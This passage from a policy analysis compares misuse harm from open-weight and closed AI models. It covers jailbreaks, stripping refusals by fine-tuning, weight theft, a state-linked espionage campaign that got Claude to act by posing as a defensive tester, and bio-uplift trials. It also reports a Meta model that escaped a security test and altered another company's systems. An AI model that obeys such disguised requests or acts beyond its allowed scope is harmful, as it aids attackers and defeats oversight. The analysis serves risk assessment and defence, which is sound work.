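The simplest way past a closed model's safeguards is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model doesn't recognise it as harmful. Developers add filters to catch such requests, but Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways around these too that take few resources. Google described a criminal service called Xanthorox that relied on jailbroken commercial models, although its sellers claimed to have their own. The sellers presumably could have used an open model instead, so the closed services' safeguards can't have been much of a barrier for their purposes.

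Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The bans could be evidence that monitoring works, because Anthropic found the accounts, or that it fails, because the accounts were in use until they were found. The analysis doesn't settle this because it doesn't include the number of malicious accounts that Anthropic never found.

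Comparing open and closed models by counting known incidents also tends to make closed models look worse than they are. When someone misuses a closed model, the developer has records and may publish a report, but misuse of a private copy of an open model may leave no sign that AI was involved.

Speed is a growing problem for monitoring. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes single operators who attacked dozens of victims in parallel and completed breaches in two to three hours. A developer that takes a day to notice would be too late to protect the first victims, though perhaps in time to protect later ones. One of the attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help much against this, because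 the customer is innocent.

Still, monitoring can uncover a good deal of misuse. The operations in the same report included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop, and Anthropic said it disrupted each one it described. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned the network. If the fraudsters had run their own model, no AI developer could have seen their requests or cut them off.

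#### Fine-tuning as a service

Customers can also strip safeguards from a closed model if its developer lets them fine-tune it. The customer sends examples, and the developer trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights. The developer can inspect the examples, but customers can disguise what they are teaching the model, and there is still no reliable way to detect this.

This narrows the gap between open and closed release but doesn't eliminate it. The trained refusals may be gone, but the developer can still filter and monitor what the altered model does, and can shut it down. An official should ask what kind of closed release a proposal involves, because Hc for the same model could be quite different on a chat website than on a service with lightly supervised fine-tuning.

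#### Theft of weights

Closed access gives no protection against an attacker who has stolen the model's weights. The thief can run and alter the model privately, as they could with an open model, and the developer may never find out. Theft is worse than open release in that defenders don't get a copy, but a thief may prefer to keep the weights secret, which limits how many people can misuse them. If the thief publishes them, the result is much the same as an open release.

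The risk of theft belongs in Hc. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm from a certain group is 10 without the model, 11 if it has only the closed service, and 16 if it has its own copy, stolen or downloaded. If the chance of theft is 20%, then

Hc = 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 16 = 12

and the gap between open and closed release is 4, where it would be 5 if theft were impossible. With a 60% chance of theft, Hc rises to 14 and the gap shrinks to 2.

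The right probability depends mostly on the attacker. An intelligence service might break into a developer's network or recruit an employee, which is well beyond most criminals. Keeping weights closed therefore protects better against criminals than against a hostile state, unless the state sells or leaks what it steals. Better security at the developer lowers Hc and widens the gap, so a well-guarded model has more protection to lose when the developer publishes it.

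### GTG-1002

The best-known test of a closed service against a capable attacker involved GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) says the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September.

The group had presented itself to Claude, Anthropic's model, as a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them.

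The trained refusals failed, and this is hard to fix because real security firms ask for the same kind of help every day. A model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders. Monitoring did better, but only after the operation was under way. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared what it had learned with government agencies and other companies. The company also improved its detection systems and added classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious use.

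If Claude's weights had been public and the group had run the model on its own machines, it could have removed the refusals and would not have needed the story about defensive tests. Anthropic would not have noticed the activity in September, banned the group or warned the victims, who would have had to discover the intrusions themselves. Other developers would not have learned what to look for. The group would have needed a lot of computing power, but a state can provide that. Claude's skill, the targets' own defences and any damage done before mid-September would have been the same.

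The size of the gap this implies depends on what the group did after the ban, since banned users can open new accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group would have breached 2 organisations without Claude, 4 with Claude before losing its accounts, and 12 with a private copy. Then 8 of the 10 extra breaches are due to openness. But if the group came back under new names and breached 6 more organisations before Anthropic noticed, Hc rises from 4 to 10, and only 2 of the 10 extra breaches are due to openness. Anthropic's account of the bans isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

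The ban didn't contain the method. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that the method, which Anthropic documented in November 2025, has since spread, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works, although admitting that a foreign state had used its product for espionage probably hurt its reputation. I would rate the gap in this case as moderate. Monitoring gave victims a warning they wouldn't otherwise have had, but the warning came after some breaches, and the group had the resources to try again.

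### Whether removable safeguards make testing pointless

Some people conclude from all this that governments shouldn't bother testing open models for safety. The version that testers examine may refuse dangerous requests, but criminals will use one that doesn't. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, takes the argument seriously and rejects it. He acknowledges that removing the safeguards can take minutes. He also describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. (This shows that the refusals were gone, not that the answer would have worked.)

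MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. The first point is weaker than he suggests. Both methods narrow the gap between closed and open models, but safeguards are still easier to remove from a model that people can download. Distillation produces a different model and leaves the closed service's safeguards in place, and fine-tuning through a service happens on machines the developer controls.

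His second point is better, because most users don't want to remove a model's safeguards, and models can do damage in ordinary use. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the same tests because its weights will be public. He seems right, since a company that downloads the model for routine use will want its safeguards to work.

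Removable safeguards are a good reason to distrust tests of refusals, but for deliberate misuse, testers can remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the stripped model gives no real help with a weapon, its weak refusals don't matter for that harm. If it does give real help, the developer finds out while it can still decide not to publish. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe.

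MacCarthy adds that a government could enforce a ban on a model that failed, because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and the law can reach the companies that provide these. A ban would make the model less convenient to get or run, which might be enough to stop an amateur. It would do little to stop a group like GTG-1002, and MacCarthy concedes that hosts outside American jurisdiction are a problem.

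### Rating the gap

An official usually won't be able to put a number on Ho − Hc, but can rate it as small, moderate or large by asking five questions about the specific claim of harm:

1. Can this attacker run the released model, or find someone who hosts a stripped copy? Zhang suggests describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.
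2. Would the closed service recognise what the attacker is doing, or does it look like legitimate work?
3. Does the attacker need one answer or weeks of help?
4. What would it cost this attacker, in data as well as computing, to restore anything the developer removed from the released model?
5. Could the attacker get around the closed service with new accounts, stolen keys, fine-tuning or stolen weights?

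| Rating | When it fits | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The attacker gets nearly the same help from the service before anyone reacts, or cannot make use of the weights | Up: independent tests in which the service stops realistic, disguised requests; cheap hosting of stripped copies |
| Moderate | The service lets some misuse through, but the developer cuts it short or warns victims | Up: records showing early detection and few returning attackers. Down: records showing the opposite |
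| Large | The service reliably blocks the misuse, while the attacker can run a stripped copy that gives full help | Down: a working jailbreak, a theft of weights, or safeguards in the released model that outside experts fail to remove |

The rating doesn't measure how bad the harm is, so a small gap in pandemic risk could matter more than a large gap in fraud risk.

Closed developers already hold much of the evidence that would settle a doubtful rating. They know how long each banned account was active and what it was used for, and they may be able to tell how often the same people came back. A government that wants to restrict open models because it considers closed ones safer could reasonably ask for those records first.

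## How long keeping weights closed delays a capability

Keeping a model closed may not protect against misuse for long. Suppose officials stop one company from publishing a model that would help the criminal gang find flaws in the water company's pump software. If another company publishes an equally able model four months later, the gang can download that one, and keeping the first model closed no longer hinders them. So the fourth step is to estimate how long the protection lasts, which depends on the lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and an open-weight model matching it.

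### The estimates

Most estimates start from an open model. The analyst gives it the same tests as a series of closed models, finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and counts the time between the two releases.

The estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. It also has a separate index for cyber skills, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which has the most recent figures, uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

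CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on the assumption that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI then compares the open model's ability with that of leading American models over time. CAISI reported the lag in months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, and its lags in the table are based on those models' release dates.

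| Estimate | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
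| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

### Why they differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests, since even a single model's lag varies from test to test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on another Artificial Analysis index. The same model was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks.

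Developers' own tests tend to flatter their models. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with closed models that were about two months old, but CAISI found it was level with models eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on those. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the gap can be overstated, because analysts often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's scores.

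It is less clear whether open models lag more on cyber skills than in general. Epoch's figures suggest that they do, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months, and it bases its estimate of the model's overall cyber skill on a single set of 41 tasks.

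The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 only if one ignores closed models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos and counts from public release. Developers may have had the same capability privately for some time before release. A developer can also announce an open model and publish its weights later, as Moonshot did with K3. RedMonk analysts say this delay is growing, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

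Most of these estimates start with an open model and look back to when closed models had the same ability. An official who knows of a dangerous ability in a closed model needs to look forward, to when an open model will have it, and that can take much longer than the published lag. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that the same model matched GPT-4's ability more than a year after GPT-4 came out. The two sources use different tests, but both could be right. When an open model overtakes several closed models at once, its lag is shortest against the newest of them. The lag at release is therefore the shortest delay among the abilities that the model makes openly available.

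For a specific harm, it is better to compare the dates when a closed model and an open model first do the dangerous task. The security company Irregular has a set of difficult hacking scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and the open model K3 has since done so too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. That suggests a lag of roughly half a year.

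For cyber skills, four to seven months seems a reasonable planning range for the lag. It also fits the 5.7 months that the research firm Lyptus found by measuring how long a task models can complete, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. It has narrowed in AISI's tests, which showed six to ten months through most of 2025, but Epoch's average for general ability rose from three months to four.

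A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model from the same spring, at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

### What a delay buys

AISI calls the gap preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capability spreads without safeguards. Suppose the water company needs D months to find and fix the flaws in its pumps, and the lag is L months. It is then exposed for

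max(0, D − L) months

With D = 6, the company is exposed for two months if L is 4 and not at all if L is 7. Both values of L are within AISI's range, so the estimates differ enough to change whether the company is exposed.

This calculation assumes that the company starts work as soon as the closed model has the capability, that the gang gets no help from the closed service in the meantime, and that it can use the open model the day it is released. The first assumption is probably the most optimistic. If the company starts two months late, it is exposed for four months when L is 4, and for one month even when L is 7.

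A rule that holds back open models lengthens L. If repairs take six months (D = 6) and L is four months, a three-month hold removes the two months of exposure, and its third month adds nothing. If repairs take two years, all three months of the hold reduce exposure, but only from 20 months to 17.

The second calculation concerns a government that can block only its own country's developers. Suppose it blocks an open release in month 2, and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model in month 5. The block delays the gang by at most three months. The delay is shorter if the gang would have needed time to learn to use the first model, or already had another that was nearly as good. This assumes that the block doesn't change the foreign developer's schedule. If that developer had planned to build on the blocked model, the block might slow it down too and delay the gang by more than three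 months.

Keeping the weights of Amazon's model Ergo closed would not have delayed access to general ability at its level, because a higher-scoring model could already be downloaded. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, and Raschka ranks it as the strongest American open model, with a score of 323. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, had been available for download since 4 November. Ergo might still be better than Kimi at some particular dangerous task, which a general index wouldn't show, so an official would need to test for the specific harm before relying on this comparison.

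### Futile, or just long enough

Opponents of controls can cite a short lag as proof that controls are futile, since businesses and researchers lose a useful model while attackers only have to wait. Even strict limits on closed models may not delay a capability for long. In November 2026, the testing company Vals found that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of simulated network attacks, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

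Others think those few months are what defenders need. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes an April warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The head of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

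The best example of defenders using the delay comes from Anthropic, which at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this account. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it, so the value of the delay depends on how many of these vulnerabilities the software's owners had repaired by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

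Both readings can accept the same lag. A block is futile if an equivalent open model is already available, as with Ergo, and a delay is worth little if defenders would finish preparing before the open model arrived anyway. Otherwise, a three-month delay prevents up to three months of harm, which could matter a lot if the harm is an attack on hospitals but very little if it is slightly better scam emails. Delay is worth something even when defenders do nothing, but then it only postpones the harm.

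The benefit of blocking a model ends when an equivalent appears, but the burden on legitimate users lasts until someone lifts the rule. A three-month delay is therefore a poor justification for a permanent ban.

### Dangers that appear after release

The calculations so far assume that officials know about the danger in advance. Often they won't, and then it is a disadvantage that released weights can't be recalled. A developer can reduce this disadvantage by staging the release, for example by running the model as a service for three months before releasing the weights.

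Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer delays publishing a model's weights for three months, and there is a 5% chance that use during that time will reveal a danger the tests missed. The danger would cause 100 units of harm if the weights were already public, but only 10 if the developer could still patch or withdraw the model. Waiting then prevents 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 units of harm on average. If users lose 2 units of benefit from the delay, waiting is worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, waiting prevents only 0.9 units, and the developer should publish at once. Waiting also prevents much less harm if another open model with the same flaw comes out in the first month.

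The chance of a late discovery may be higher than it looks, because people can get more out of a model without changing its weights. Lyptus found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours with its standard allowance of text, and 10.5 hours with five times as much. Lyptus estimates that the length of these tasks has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the gain is equivalent to about ten months of progress. A developer's tests before publishing the weights may therefore understate what the model can do.

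### What it takes to run a large model

Even at half a byte per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips that CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take ten of them just to hold K3. @IT reports that RedMonk considers it impractical to run K3 locally. A state can rent the chips, as can a hospital or gang with enough money, but a lone amateur probably can't afford to keep them running.

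An amateur doesn't need to run a large model privately, however, because hosting companies sell access to open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that competition between these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. At those prices, hardware limits who can run a large model privately much more than who can use one. An attacker who uses a host gives up some secrecy, since the host could notice the attack and close the account, although it may have little reason to check for attacks.

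Attackers who use only their own computers must wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI within a year. The lag therefore depends on the attacker. If the water company needs six months, a gang that can rent servers might have a two-month opening, while an amateur with a home computer might have to wait twelve months and would have none. Epoch's finding concerns general performance and predates K3, so twelve months is a rough guess for any particular hacking skill.

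## Applying the test to biological weapons

The usual worry is that a model will let someone without the necessary skill start a pandemic. A testable version of this claim is that a person with an undergraduate science degree, working alone, will succeed in making a known pathogen more often with a downloaded model than through the developer's service. Openness matters here because it makes the model easier to customize and its use harder to monitor. A trained team trying to make a new pathogen is a different case because it starts with more knowledge and needs different help.

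Researchers have mostly studied the capability side of this claim, meaning how much the models themselves help an amateur.

### What models add in the laboratory

The best evidence on amateurs comes from a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

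Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the expected harm from amateurs is 10 without models and is proportional to their success at such tasks, it would be about 14 with models, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 26.

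People with models did get further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. At growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

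Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The two results are compatible if models mainly help with information and beginners struggle mainly with bench work. Models would then help beginners more as machines or hired laboratories took over more of the bench work.

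The trial ended in August 2025, so it can't show what newer models do, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and more practised users might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

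### Anthropic's two thresholds

Newer models may well help more. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, explains that these are known weapons, meaning ones that someone has developed before.

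The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now reaches it if it could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it was treating its closed model Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but judged the model fell short of CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for previous models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

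The CB-1 rating is partly a precaution. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make these weapons. The CB-2 judgement depends a good deal on how the threshold is worded. An earlier version covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic describes the change in wording as a clarification. But a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

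Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 also falls short of CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out how much that conclusion depends on labour-intensive tests, which are presumably hard to repeat for every release. In February 2026 Anthropic had already warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible", as Zhang recounts in the taxonomy of attackers.

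The evidence on capability has therefore changed since 2024, when NTIA's *Public Safety* stated that no model at the time offered uplift over information on the internet. Nobody has shown in a laboratory that a 2026 model lets an amateur make a weapon, but the developer of one such model can no longer rule it out.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Mythos 5 is a closed model, so Anthropic's findings don't show what publishing weights would add. OpenAI studied that question before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

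The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it to answer biology questions with a web browser. For this training they used material from experts and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. Then they compared the resulting model with human experts, with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

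The table combines results from that study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
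| Finding errors in published protocols | Median 42% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower | Clearly better |

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other three tests. The model card, which covers a slightly different version, shows o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

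OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little. The altered gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most of the tests, some existing open model already performed nearly as well as the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI acknowledged that release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

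OpenAI tested whether releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already get. It didn't compare gpt-oss as a download with gpt-oss as a service, so the results don't measure Ho − Hc. Using a version of o3 that doesn't refuse also assumes that attackers can get past o3's safeguards. If most amateurs can't, that comparison makes the release look safer than it was. The comparison with other open models doesn't have this problem. It probably favoured caution, because OpenAI hadn't given those models the same harmful training and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

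Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a web browser. An amateur who downloads a copy with the refusals removed and connects it to the web might therefore get much of the benefit without spending millions.

### Whether the conclusion holds for better models

The conclusion seems right for August 2025. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had o3 and several other leading models without classifiers, and the models helped them only modestly. An open model weaker than o3 would probably not have helped them much more.

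But OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was below the High level can't apply to later models for long. A month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. According to the study, even small open models could reach that level if progress continued. If open models trail closed ones in biology by four to seven months, as in hacking, an open model with Mythos 5's biological abilities would be on the internet between October 2026 and January 2027. It could take longer, since the estimated lag doesn't come from biology tests.

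Once an open model does reach that level, its developer can argue only that other open models are nearly as dangerous. The strength of that argument can change within weeks, because it depends on which other models are available. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and the altered gpt-oss generally beat R1 in SecureBio's tests. Partway through the work, Moonshot and Alibaba released stronger models, and gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance by comparison. OpenAI's researchers recognised that small increases in risk can add up, and wanted developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

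### Why an answer isn't uplift

CivAI's alarming poliovirus demonstration, which MacCarthy recounts, proves only that the model's refusals were gone. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that removing refusals works because refusal training teaches a model not to use what it knows but leaves the knowledge in the weights. OpenAI saw the same effect when gpt-oss's score on the long questions about biological threats rose from about 0% to above the expert score, partly because the model had stopped refusing.

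Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with the model and what the same person would achieve without it. To claim uplift from the demonstration, CivAI would need to show that the answer was correct, that the person could not have found it elsewhere, and that having it made success in a laboratory more likely. One conversation can't establish the last two. Hong and colleagues' participants could use models with no safety classifier blocking their requests, and they still completed the core tasks no more often than people without models.

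### What the closed service would stop

Anthropic offers the public a safeguarded version of Mythos 5, called Fable 5. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions switches the user to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also requires users to let it keep their data for 30 days. An amateur asking about pathogens would therefore get a weaker model and leave a record. If Anthropic published the weights, the same person could use the stronger model in private.

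Amateurs need a lot of help, which should also make them easier to catch on a closed service. Participants in the laboratory trial sent models an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the eight weeks. That gives a developer many chances to notice, although a lot of the questions would look like ordinary coursework.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study provides contrary evidence, since 89.6% of its participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to weapons despite the models' safeguards. If that still held for the best closed services, Hc would be close to Ho and openness would add little. Fable 5's filter seems much stricter than the safeguards in that study, but it needs independent testing with disguised questions. For now, it is reasonable to rate the gap between Hc and Ho for amateurs as large when a closed service uses a filter this strict, and small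 when it relies mostly on trained refusals.

### Attack and defence

The analysis so far leaves out what defenders gain from open models. The industry letter's signatories expect broad access to favour defenders, but Amodei's post for Anthropic gives biology as the counterexample. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccine development, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case.

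The signatories' argument works best for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can write a fix and send it to every user within days. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. A model might shorten the design stage, but design is only part of the delay. If preparing a defence takes two years, a six-month lag still leaves the public exposed for 18 months.

Amodei's argument has a weak point as well, because an attack also has slow physical stages. NTIA pointed out that producing a pathogen takes expertise and equipment, and about 95% of the trial's participants failed at a simplified version of the work. These stages make the attacker slower than Amodei fears, but the asymmetry remains because one success could be enough to start a pandemic, while the defence has to reach whole populations.

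The case for open weights is weaker still. Vaccine makers, hospitals and public health agencies are identifiable organisations, so the developer of a closed model could check who they are and give them a version with fewer restrictions. An amateur attacker would find that check much harder to pass. Open weights would still help researchers whom a developer won't serve, or whose legitimate questions a filter as broad as Fable 5's keeps blocking, and those researchers could lose a lot without them. But in biology, open weights probably help attackers more than defenders once a model is good enough to help an amateur.

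Neither side has measured this. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing models before release, but such tests can measure only how much a model helps an attacker, not how much faster the world would produce a vaccine.

### Greenblatt's costs and benefits

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that publishing the weights might be worth it even if openness adds a great deal of biological risk. He estimates that openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, roughly the CB-1 level, would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them closed with high-quality safeguards. In the terms used here, that is an estimate of Ho − Hc with a well-defended closed service.

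Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million and thinks these models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of the estimate must come from a somewhat higher probability or from worse outcomes. He mentions that one attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. He also says the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to carry out such an attack.

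Greenblatt values the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But the risk that AI systems will escape human control changes his answer. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study how models work and how to make them safe, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

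That is about 1.6 billion people. A year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced this toll by about one part in 16,000. So if he is right about the size of the danger, even a tiny benefit to safety research would justify release. If the danger is a thousand times smaller, open releases would have to remove a sixteenth of it every year, and it is hard to believe they would.

The argument also depends on open weights reducing the risk of takeover on balance. Greenblatt admits they could increase it, for example by helping outsiders build more capable systems. If that effect were even slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, his numbers would count heavily against release. An effect of one part in 16,000 is far too small to measure, and its direction is uncertain, so it is a weak reason to accept a much more concrete risk of pandemics.

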